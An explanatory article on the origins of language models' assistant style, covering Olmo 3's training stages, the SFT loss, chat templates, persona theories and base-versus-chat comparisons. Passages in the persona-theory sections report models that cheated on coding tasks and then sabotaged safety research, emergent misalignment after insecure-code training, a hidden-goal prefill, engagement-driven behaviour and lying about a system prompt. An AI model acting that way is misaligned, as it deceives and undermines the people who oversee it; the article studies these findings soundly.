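# Where the assistant style of language models comes from, and how far supervised fine-tuning reproduces it

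## What assistant style is and how models are trained to show it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a large body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model further to hold a conversation, and the result is called a post-trained model. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on post-trained models. Post-trained models from different companies write in a very similar manner, called assistant style. Their answers use headings and bullet lists, keep a polite and even tone, refer to the model as an AI, and often close with a caveat or an offer of more help.

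Assistant style has three parts. Formatting covers lists, headings, bold type and length. Tone covers politeness, hedging and enthusiasm. Framing is the assumption that an AI is speaking and that its job is to serve a user. These parts can occur separately. For example, a recipe site can use numbered steps without presenting the speaker as an AI, and a model can call itself an AI in plain paragraphs. Each part may therefore have its own origin.

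Take the question "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Both continuations below are invented, as illustrations. A base model has seen many such questions on forums, and might carry on as the person asking:

> It was my dad's and I've already tried salt. Also, is the dry cleaner on Mill Road any good? EDIT: sorry, should have said the shirt is white.

A chat model would produce something closer to this:

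> Great question! Here's how to treat a red wine stain:
>
> 1. **Blot** the stain with a clean cloth. Avoid rubbing.
> 2. **Soak** the shirt in cold water with a little detergent.
> 3. **Wash** it as usual, and check the stain before drying.
>
> Always read the care label first. As an AI, I can't see the shirt, but I'm happy to help further if you tell me how old the stain is!

The same base model might list the same three steps if the text before them looked like the top of a household-tips page, so the difference need not be one of knowledge. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text.

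### The stages of training

Most developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its Olmo 3 models are the easiest to follow from start to finish because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate models for every stage alongside their paper, *Olmo 3*. The table lists the training stages for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version meant for ordinary chat.

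| Stage | What the model trains on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and encyclopedia text | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics and code, questions with answers, instruction data | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts paired with responses to imitate | 2.15 million prompts, 3.4 billion tokens |
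| Preference optimisation | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts only, with automatic scores for the model's own answers | 172,000 prompts |

Newer open models keep this order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The early stages also typically use far more tokens than the later ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, 3.2 trillion for midtraining and 37.5 billion for everything afterwards.

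Pretraining text is mostly human writing, and Ettinger and colleagues kept collections of chat and question-answer pairs out of it. Chatbot text can still influence this stage in two ways. Their web crawl runs to the end of December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it can contain pages that chatbots wrote. They also ranked web pages with a quality classifier, a small program trained to tell good pages from ordinary ones. Its examples of good text included human answers from a Reddit forum and two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They included the highest-ranked pages up to seven times in the training mix and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This presumably tilts the mix towards pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, whoever wrote them.

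Developers openly include assistant responses in midtraining data. The Olmo mix holds 1.1 billion tokens from an earlier fine-tuning set, Tülu 3, and 5 billion from Flan, a collection of older language-processing tasks rephrased as instructions. Together that is nearly twice the 3.4 billion tokens of the later Instruct SFT stage, though it is a small part of the 100 billion tokens in the mix. Sources labelled synthetic make up well over half of the whole mix. Developers have a good reason to include this data, since the base model's average benchmark score fell from 50.7 to 48.8 when Ettinger and colleagues left out the instruction data and the worked reasoning. But Olmo 3 Base has therefore already been trained on a great many instructions with answers, so comparing it with the finished chat model does not give a clean before-and-after comparison.

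SFT continues next-token training on example prompts with responses worth copying. The Instruct model's SFT used 3.4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the pretraining total. But the model received more fine-tuning than that, because its training started from a sister model that had already gone through SFT on 45 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between responses rather than on examples to imitate. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo uses, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Olmo's main recipe uses no human judges. In one set of pairs, the preferred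 response comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For another set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges responses from a pool of models.

Both sets favoured longer responses, because larger models write more and model judges tend to score longer answers higher. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues saw models pick up this bias along with the intended signal, so one element of assistant style came at least partly from the judging. To limit it, they capped the length difference at 100 tokens in the chat portions of the data.

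RLVR can also influence style, because programs don't score every response. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check that a response obeys a stated constraint, and none of this rewards politeness. But about 29% of the prompts at this stage of Olmo's training are general chat, which no program can verify. A language model scores those responses and is instructed to consider helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate level of detail.

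### The fine-tuning loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a prompt *P* and a response made of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the usual SFT loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(r_t \mid P, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the example response's token at position *t*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that response. A token adds almost nothing to the sum when *p* is close to 1, and adds more as *p* falls. In practice, developers average over response tokens so that the result does not grow with the amount of data.

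Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Peru and the example response has three tokens: "Sure", a comma, and "Lima". (This invented example omits the marker that ends a response.) Before fine-tuning, the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90. With natural logarithms, the three loss terms are 2.996, 0.223 and 0.105, which sum to 3.324. "Sure" accounts for 90% of the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.50 and changes nothing else, its term falls to 0.693 and the total to 1.021.

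The model in this example could already predict Peru's capital, so nearly all the training signal came from the word that carries the tone. The formula has no separate term for style and treats a cheerful opening, a bullet point and a fact alike. Its largest terms come from whatever the base model would not have written, including any fact it had not learned.

The sum runs over response tokens only. The model receives the prompt as input but is not trained to predict it, which developers call masking the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's part and not the user's, and that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts.

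The standard practice in instruction tuning, which gives prompt tokens zero weight in the loss and response tokens full weight, may not be well supported by evidence. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of these weights. The standard setting never gave the best average benchmark score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. Some of that margin surely comes from selection, because the best setting was the highest scorer of 35 on the same benchmarks that measured the gain. Benchmark scores also don't measure style, but the researchers suggest an explanation that is relevant to it, which is that full weight on response tokens may encourage a model to memorise common response patterns.

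### The chat template

A conversation reaches the model as one long string of tokens, so a chat template uses special tokens to mark who is speaking. One opens the user's turn, one opens the assistant's, and one ends a response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, converted twelve datasets to a single chat template and computed the loss only on the tokens after the assistant marker, up to and including the end marker. The model therefore learns when to stop as well as what to write. In the formula above, the markers that open the two turns belong to *P*, while the end marker is the last response token, *r*ₙ. Every example of assistant style in SFT comes directly after the same few tokens, so they become a very strong cue for that style.

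Šekrst measured how strongly the template affects a model's answers. When fine-tuned models received prompts without it, most of their trained self-description disappeared and they wrote much more like base models. Removing the template changed the answers more than any rewording of the question did. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The test covered self-description rather than bullet points, so the result mainly concerns framing.

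Special tokens can also cause problems if they are introduced too early. When Ettinger and colleagues left them in the instruction data used for midtraining, the resulting base models scattered the tokens through their output. The score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The score was 46.02 when the same template was written in ordinary text. The team removed the template from midtraining altogether and separated messages with blank lines. By contrast, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes midtraining data that includes records of AI agents at work, formatted in the chat template. Training on such data exposes a base model to the assistant's cue before SFT begins.

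### Who wrote the responses

SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so it matters who wrote them. OpenAI paid contractors to write demonstrations for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Volunteers then wrote a similar open set for Open Assistant, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote another for Dolly.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, needed only 1,000 examples to fine-tune their model, most of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and Reddit. They used the result to argue for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training mainly teaches a format. The way they chose and edited the examples shows what style they wanted from an assistant. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, used "I" or "my", or mentioned other answers, and they kept lists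 and code blocks. In wikiHow articles they changed "This article" to "The following answer". Text from these two sites needed little more than this automatic tidying, which suggests that much of the formatting already existed in human writing. Highly upvoted Reddit answers tended to be jokes, so they picked suitable ones by hand. They also wrote 200 prompts and answered them in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

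Meanwhile, developers were increasingly using models to write the training data. Self-Instruct used the original GPT-3, a base model, to generate both instructions and responses. Alpaca took its 52,000 responses from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. A later version, GPT4-Alpaca, replaced those responses with GPT-4's, which were on average two and a half times as long, according to figures from Wang and colleagues. Responses in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had posted online, were about twelve times as long as those in Self-Instruct. Changing the source of the responses was therefore enough to change the length a fine-tuned model would learn to imitate.

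In the open mixtures of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, models write most of the responses, and casual chat is a minority of the material. Of Olmo 3's 2.15 million Instruct prompts, about one in seven comes from WildChat or Open Assistant. The rest are mainly mathematics, code, logic problems, tool use, safety and precise instructions. Open Assistant now supplies only 7,132 prompts, a third of one percent of the total. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with ones from GPT-4.1, and also used OpenAI models for the tool-use examples.

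Olmo's developers also removed responses that mentioned other model developers, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity to the mixture for the reasoning model. They deliberately attend to framing because a model that introduces itself under a competitor's name is embarrassing. None of the filters they list removes a response for its tone or layout, so both enter the training data unchanged from the model that wrote the response.

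### Four possible sources

A bullet list in a chat model's answer could therefore come from any of four sources. People wrote lists, courteous replies and how-to guides long before chatbots existed, and pretraining on their text may make the whole style available to the model. Chatbot text may also have entered the pretraining data, either through the web crawl or because developers added it; *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining alone. The responses used in SFT may teach the style directly. Or human or machine judges may have preferred answers in that style.

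These are hard to separate because each one influences the others. GPT-4.1 had already been through preference training when it wrote responses for Olmo, so SFT passes the preferences of OpenAI's judges on to Olmo, and would do so even if Olmo's developers skipped preference optimisation. Studying the base model doesn't solve the problem when midtraining contains billions of tokens of instructions and answers. One way around this is to use an older model, as Šekrst did with Pythia, whose pretraining corpus, the Pile, dates from before assistant transcripts were widely available. Šekrst also used OLMo 2, whose corpus includes them.

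## Theories of where the assistant character comes from

An inventory of training data shows what text went into a model, but not why a network that has learned to continue every kind of writing ends up with one style. Most theorists start from the idea, stated in the opening lines of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), that a base model can already play many characters and post-training teaches it to play a particular one, the AI assistant. If so, courtesy, caveats and numbered steps can arrive together, because a writer who uses one of them tends to use the others. The competing idea is that post-training builds behaviour that no character in the pretraining text had. If it does this piece by piece, each element of the style needs its own examples or reward.

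### Simulators and role play

A base model trains on interviews, novels and forum threads, and to predict them well it has to learn how different kinds of people talk. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. A developer makes a chatbot from a base model by starting the conversation with a hidden text that announces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives some sample exchanges. The model continues the text in the way its training data makes most likely, which is with a reply that fits the description. Shanahan and colleagues think models play the helpful AI well because the training set contains many examples of such behaviour. These could come from help-desk transcripts, earlier chatbots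 and fiction about robots.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows with each new line of the conversation. They consider the word "role-play" misleading because it suggests an actor who has studied one part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the player regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it had not chosen one beforehand.

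This account concerns the base model, before any reinforcement learning. It explains how a prompt can produce an assistant, but not what post-training changes.

### A character without an original

The AI assistant had no original for models to imitate, whereas a model asked to write as Abraham Lincoln can draw on his letters and speeches. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers began with a very underspecified character, and that models filled the gaps partly from what people had written about language models. In the forum discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist added that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by somebody early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or supplied by models where nobody had specified anything. Even having the assistant describe itself as an AI was a choice, though nostalgebraist thinks it was the right one because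 it is honest.

If this is correct, the next model learns what the assistant character is like from chatbot text in its pretraining data, as well as seeing examples of bullet points. The assistant's style could then pass from one generation of models to the next without any developer intending it.

The essay *the void* also raises the concern that writing about dangerous AI could help produce it. The commenter evhub agreed with nearly all of the essay but doubted that talk of future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Another commenter replied that many different characters could have produced the same well-behaved training transcripts, and that stories about AI influence which of them a model ends up with. The same reasoning applies to style, since example responses fix the visible layout but leave much of the speaker's character to pretraining.

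To test whether a thin character causes problems, one participant proposed training one model to be Lincoln and another to be an invented assistant, then comparing them. The Lincoln model's answers would be judged by their consistency with what Lincoln wrote. Problems that appeared only in the invented assistant would suggest that its character was poorly written.

### The persona selection model

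In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, named these ideas and stated them more exactly. They don't claim that the basic idea is original. They start from the premises that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, with which users mostly interact. Askell and colleagues showed in 2021 that a base model can already produce a rough version of the Assistant when given a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations.

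Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For a character *c*, a prompt *x* and a training response *y*, the update has the form of Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

In a selection theory, training on a response raises the probability of the characters likely to write it and lowers that of the others. Suppose a base model gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is a courteous expert and a 99% chance that it is a random forum poster, and the expert is 100 times as likely to write the training response. One example raises the probability of the expert to about 50%, and a second like it raises it to 99%. Real fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and need not follow this arithmetic, but the example shows why we should expect large changes from little data if the theory is right.

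Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning that changed models' behavior well beyond what the training examples covered. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write the training response. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, describes a similar case from the company's own work, in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. The effect went away when the prompts explicitly asked for cheating. On this theory, that is because a person who cheats on request need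 not be malicious. By the same reasoning, an SFT set of tidy, patient answers should teach a model to add caveats even on subjects where no example had one.

The behavioural evidence is more mixed. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it. Marks and colleagues also cite an answer about sugar cravings, formatted with headings, bold type and bullets, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weaker evidence for a simulated human, because popular science writers often use those phrases and a model could copy them without simulating anybody.

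The theory implies that developers should consider what each training response suggests about the character who gives it. For example, a model that has to keep its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) confidential could deny having one or decline to reveal it. Both responses protect the secret, but the denial is a lie, and training on it may select a character who lies in other situations. Tone also matters, because a model trained to answer abusive users with unbroken eagerness may come to represent the Assistant as someone who hides frustration.

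Marks and colleagues also want developers to write about admirable AI characters and add this text to pretraining or midtraining, because fiction includes bad examples such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI led to better-behaved assistants, while extra text about malign AI had the opposite effect. This is direct evidence that pretraining text about AI can influence the finished assistant, at least in its conduct.

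### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant, and any goals belong to the Assistant.

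Other views fall in between. A second human-like character might play the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. The network might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant later goes bad, although nothing in the Assistant's own psychology suggests it will. Or post-training might add a simple router that switches between personas. If a developer trained for user engagement, the router could learn to switch personas whenever the user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas did.

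Models' behavior outside the chat format offers some evidence against a hidden agent with steady aims, which would presumably show itself more often there. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat template, it continued the request as though it were part of a programming notebook's metadata. Šekrst's small models also lost most of their trained self-description without the template. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject. A pure text predictor would have continued the list, so post-training had changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's dialogue.

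### Whether post-training builds something new

Reinforcement learning can produce purposeful behaviour without any characters to draw on. Networks that started with random weights and saw no human games reached superhuman play at chess and Go. A language model starts with a great deal of human text, so experiments are needed to show how much post-training adds. Those that Marks and colleagues cite have mixed results. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

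Marks and colleagues still expect selection to explain most of an assistant's conduct, because chat training mainly involves behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show, and a network can produce that behavior most simply by reusing what it has already learned. They accept that this argument may weaken as the use of reinforcement learning grows. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist writes that the characters seem to be getting less coherent even as the models become more capable, which would fit with that possibility. This is one experienced user's impression, and nobody has yet measured it.

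Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to the persona selection model. One asked which character in the pretraining text could account for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose relations with some users the commenter called parasitic. That behaviour looked more like a result of rewarding the model for engagement. Another pointed out that the theory allows post-training to teach new abilities, such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and asked why post-training could not also teach new inclinations. This is a serious difficulty for the Bayesian version, because under Bayes' rule a character with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples follow. Marks and colleagues respond to the tool case by treating the format as a new fact about an existing character. But a defender could describe almost any new habit that way, including frequent use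 of bullet points, and the theory would then rule out very little.

A third commenter said directly that the theory was too flexible. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had left models harmless, supporters could have counted that as a success too. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate, because about a sixth of them gave every user full permissions on a file for no reason. The author added that what matters is the rise in malicious behaviour over the original model, and that this comparison cancels out the initial rarity of malicious programmers. The commenter did not accept the point about the code but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reply is convincing on emergent misalignment, but the commenter was right that surprising predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than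 explanations of known results.

A commenter who cited the scenario *AI 2027* took a middle position, arguing that heavy reinforcement learning gradually distorts the original character until it can no longer be distinguished from the network. A co-author of the post compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but now look very different. On that account, the Assistant would descend from characters in human text without resembling any of them.

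### A preference on the user's turn

An experiment in the original post tested the boundary between the character and the network. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether the user requests a harmless task, such as working out the odds of a dice roll, or a harmful one, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the next word is still part of the user's message. In one example where heads led to the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically treated such coins as fair.

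In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote each pair in four versions, swapping the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. Across the resulting 400 items, a preference for the word "heads", or for the task mentioned first, would cancel out. The bias is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, after scaling the two to sum to 1, so a fair coin has a bias of zero.

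| Post-trained model | Bias | Probability of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.577 | 79% |

Base models showed almost no bias at any size, except for a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Nguyen reports that the bias grows with size within each family, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scores above the 32-billion one in these results. A small Gemma model leaned slightly towards harm, and nobody has found out why.

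These results are hard to explain if the Assistant is a character that the model plays only on its own turns. The SFT loss usually covers only response tokens, so training doesn't directly teach the model what users say next. Indirect evidence should push the other way, because safety data contains many harmful requests, which would make users who send them seem more common. Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, always in reply to ordinary requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the assistant's answers also changed the model's prediction of the user, with the bias falling to −0.01, −0.17 and −0.14 respectively.

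The bias also correlated with the assistant's preferences. Nguyen asked each model, in the assistant turn, which task in a pair it would rather do. The harmful tasks a model rejected most strongly tended to bias the coin most, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models in the table.

Intermediate checkpoints of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show that the bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. The parallel reasoning model, Think, went through the same sequence of stages but never developed the bias. Nguyen attributes the difference to the DPO data, which consisted of ranked chat responses for Instruct and ranked reasoning for Think. That is plausible, but the two pipelines differ in other ways, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by swapping their preference data.

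Nguyen offers two explanations, both consistent with the data. The Assistant may still be a character on top of a neutral predictor, with traits that affect how the model represents other speakers. Or post-training may have changed the predictor itself, so that it can't be cleanly separated from the character. Nguyen suggests training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias on the user's turn changes with the character. The experiment measured only a choice between heads and tails, so it is unknown whether politeness or list-making also spreads to predicted users.

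### What the theories predict

If post-training selects a style the base model has already learned, the right prompt should bring out much of the assistant style before any fine-tuning, perhaps even refusals. By the argument of *the void*, a model whose corpus predates chatbots should be able to imitate a courteous human expert, but its portrayal of an AI assistant should be vague or borrowed from science fiction. If post-training builds the style instead, prompting a base model should produce only disconnected fragments of it.

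If SFT selects a character the model already learned in pretraining, a small set of examples should be enough, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Those examples should also change habits they never showed. For example, a few hundred plain-text answers in a warm, professional tone might lead a model to use bullet lists, if the matching character in its pretraining text used them. A construction theory predicts that the model would copy the warmth without adding lists. It also predicts steady gains from more data, whereas selection predicts an early plateau. Preference training complicates this comparison, since the Olmo result suggests that some traits take hold only at that stage.

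Selection implies that post-training mostly makes existing representations of helpful, professional characters more active, while construction implies that it creates new ones. Marks and colleagues cite work that found some features specific to post-trained models, often tied to refusals or the chat template. In one study, these made up under 1% of all features. This small share does not show which theory is right, because a few new features could still control much of what a user sees. If the predictor has changed, as in Nguyen's second reading, the base and post-trained models should also differ before the assistant's turn, while they process the user's words.

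## The same prompts given to base and post-trained models

The most direct way to find out how much of the style a base model already has is to give it and its post-trained version the same prompts and compare what they write. Both models should come from one family, so that they share a pretraining corpus. The prompts need to match because style also depends on the kind of text requested, such as a recipe or a sonnet. The texts should be about equally long, since a longer text has more room for headings and caveats. Any remaining difference should come from post-training, or from something the researchers failed to match.

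### Continuing text that people wrote

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared eight base models with their post-trained versions on scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They gave each model the first 75 to 100 tokens of 100 texts of each kind and had it write continuations. The original author's own continuation served as the human version. The researchers kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one.

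Their first test measured how much of each continuation already existed in human writing. They built a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens, using text from before 2023 wherever they could filter by date. For a text *t* of *N* words, let ℓᵢ be the length in words of the longest run that starts at word *i* and appears somewhere in the index. The overlap density is the average of these lengths:

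$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Suppose the invented text is "the cat sat on Jupiter", and the index contains "the cat sat on" and "on Jupiter" but no longer phrase from the text that includes either. The five positions score 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a density of 12/5, or 2.4. A second measure, coverage, is the share of words in matches of ten words or more.

| Domain | Density: human | Density: base | Density: post-trained | Coverage: human | Coverage: base | Coverage: post-trained |
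|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

Human text scored highest and post-trained text lowest in every domain. The human lead is partly an artefact, because the index includes some of the collections that supplied the human texts, so a human continuation can match itself. The difference between the two models is more informative. Density was 6% lower in post-trained text than in base text for opinion pieces, and 31% lower for news. Memorisation may inflate this difference too, because a base model trained on a news story might reproduce a few sentences of it when given the opening, and would then score well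 without having a more human style.

The second test used AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector tested that did not flag post-trained text more often than base text, and it also wrongly flagged more human text.

Text from base models also has detectable signs of machine authorship. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes another detector, DivEye, which uses variation in how predictable a text is. On text from eight versions of Olmo 3 7B, its accuracy was 97.33% for the base model and 100% for versions trained with DPO. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero presumably learn mainly from the output of chat products, so they could miss base text simply because it is unfamiliar.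 They detect more specific signs, most of which post-training adds.

None of these tasks calls for a bullet list or an offer of further help, so the results only cover how a model writes continuous prose. They can't show where headings and phrases like "As an AI" come from.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, counted specific stylistic habits, which a detector's score doesn't identify. They took 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic papers to podcast transcripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the author's own second passage on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. Four of the models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, in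 two sizes, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate (for example, "holding a lamp" in "She crossed the room, holding a lamp"). They also used one and a half to two times as many nominalisations as humans did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models came no closer to human style than smaller ones.

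GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The larger instruction-tuned Llama overused "unease" and "palpable". Base models also overused words, but the words had no common theme. The smaller base model's most overused word was "Deborah", largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times. Post-training seems to have replaced accidental repetition like this with consistent word preferences. However, OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so the evidence that tuning caused the change comes only from Llama.

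Post-trained models write in dense, noun-heavy grammar, in addition to using lists, being courteous and speaking as an AI. This grammar makes them recognisable even in plain paragraphs, and it remained when they were explicitly asked to match another writer's style.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, partly repeated this work on a British English corpus and a Czech one. They summarised many grammatical features in a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is, and measured how far each model's text shifted from the human original. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts. They could not make this comparison in Czech because the base models they tried mostly failed to write coherent text.

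They also found that the effect of tuning depended on genre. When they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in text-completion mode with its chat version, fiction changed most on the first two dimensions, while news and academic writing hardly changed. This suggests that tuning makes prose more informational, which has little effect on text that is already informational. However, the completion version had also been through RLHF, so this was not a true base model comparison.

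In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles. They found less variety of grammar and word types in newer instruction-tuned models than in older base models, while human articles from the two periods barely differed. But the newer models also differed in size and pretraining data, and their prompt told them to write as professional journalists. The drop is consistent with the results from Llama pairs, but because these models weren't matched pairs, we can't tell how much of it came from tuning.

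### Which words change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared models one token at a time, using questions of the kind people put to chatbots. They first had the chat model answer a question *q*, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position *t*, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and looked up where it ranked the chat model's next token *o*ₜ:

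$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } p_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

A rank of 1 means both models had the same first choice, and Lin and colleagues call such a position unshifted. Ranks 2 and 3 are marginal, and ranks of 4 or more are shifted. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens over 1,000 questions were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Shifted tokens were similarly rare between Llama 2 and Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from it by SFT, and between Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version.

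Most of the shifted tokens carried the assistant style. They included "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" at the start of an answer, "Here" and "1" at the start of a list, and "However", "sorry" and "Remember" before a caveat or refusal. Tokens that stated facts tended not to shift. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices already included "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model.

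The small number of shifted tokens shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not that it would begin one. Suppose an answer begins "Great question! Here are three steps", and the base model ranks "Great" 40th but, given that word, ranks each later token first. (These ranks are invented.) The method then counts one shifted token, although the base model would almost never have written the sentence. An answer of 250 tokens with 8% shifted has 20 shifted tokens, and a different choice at any of them could lead to a different kind of text.

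The two models can also rank a token similarly but give it very different probabilities. If the base model gives a list marker a 30% chance and the chat model gives it 95%, the position may still count as unshifted, even though the chat model writes lists far more often. Any two competent models will also agree on many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, so part of the 77.7% is little evidence of how post-training changes a model.

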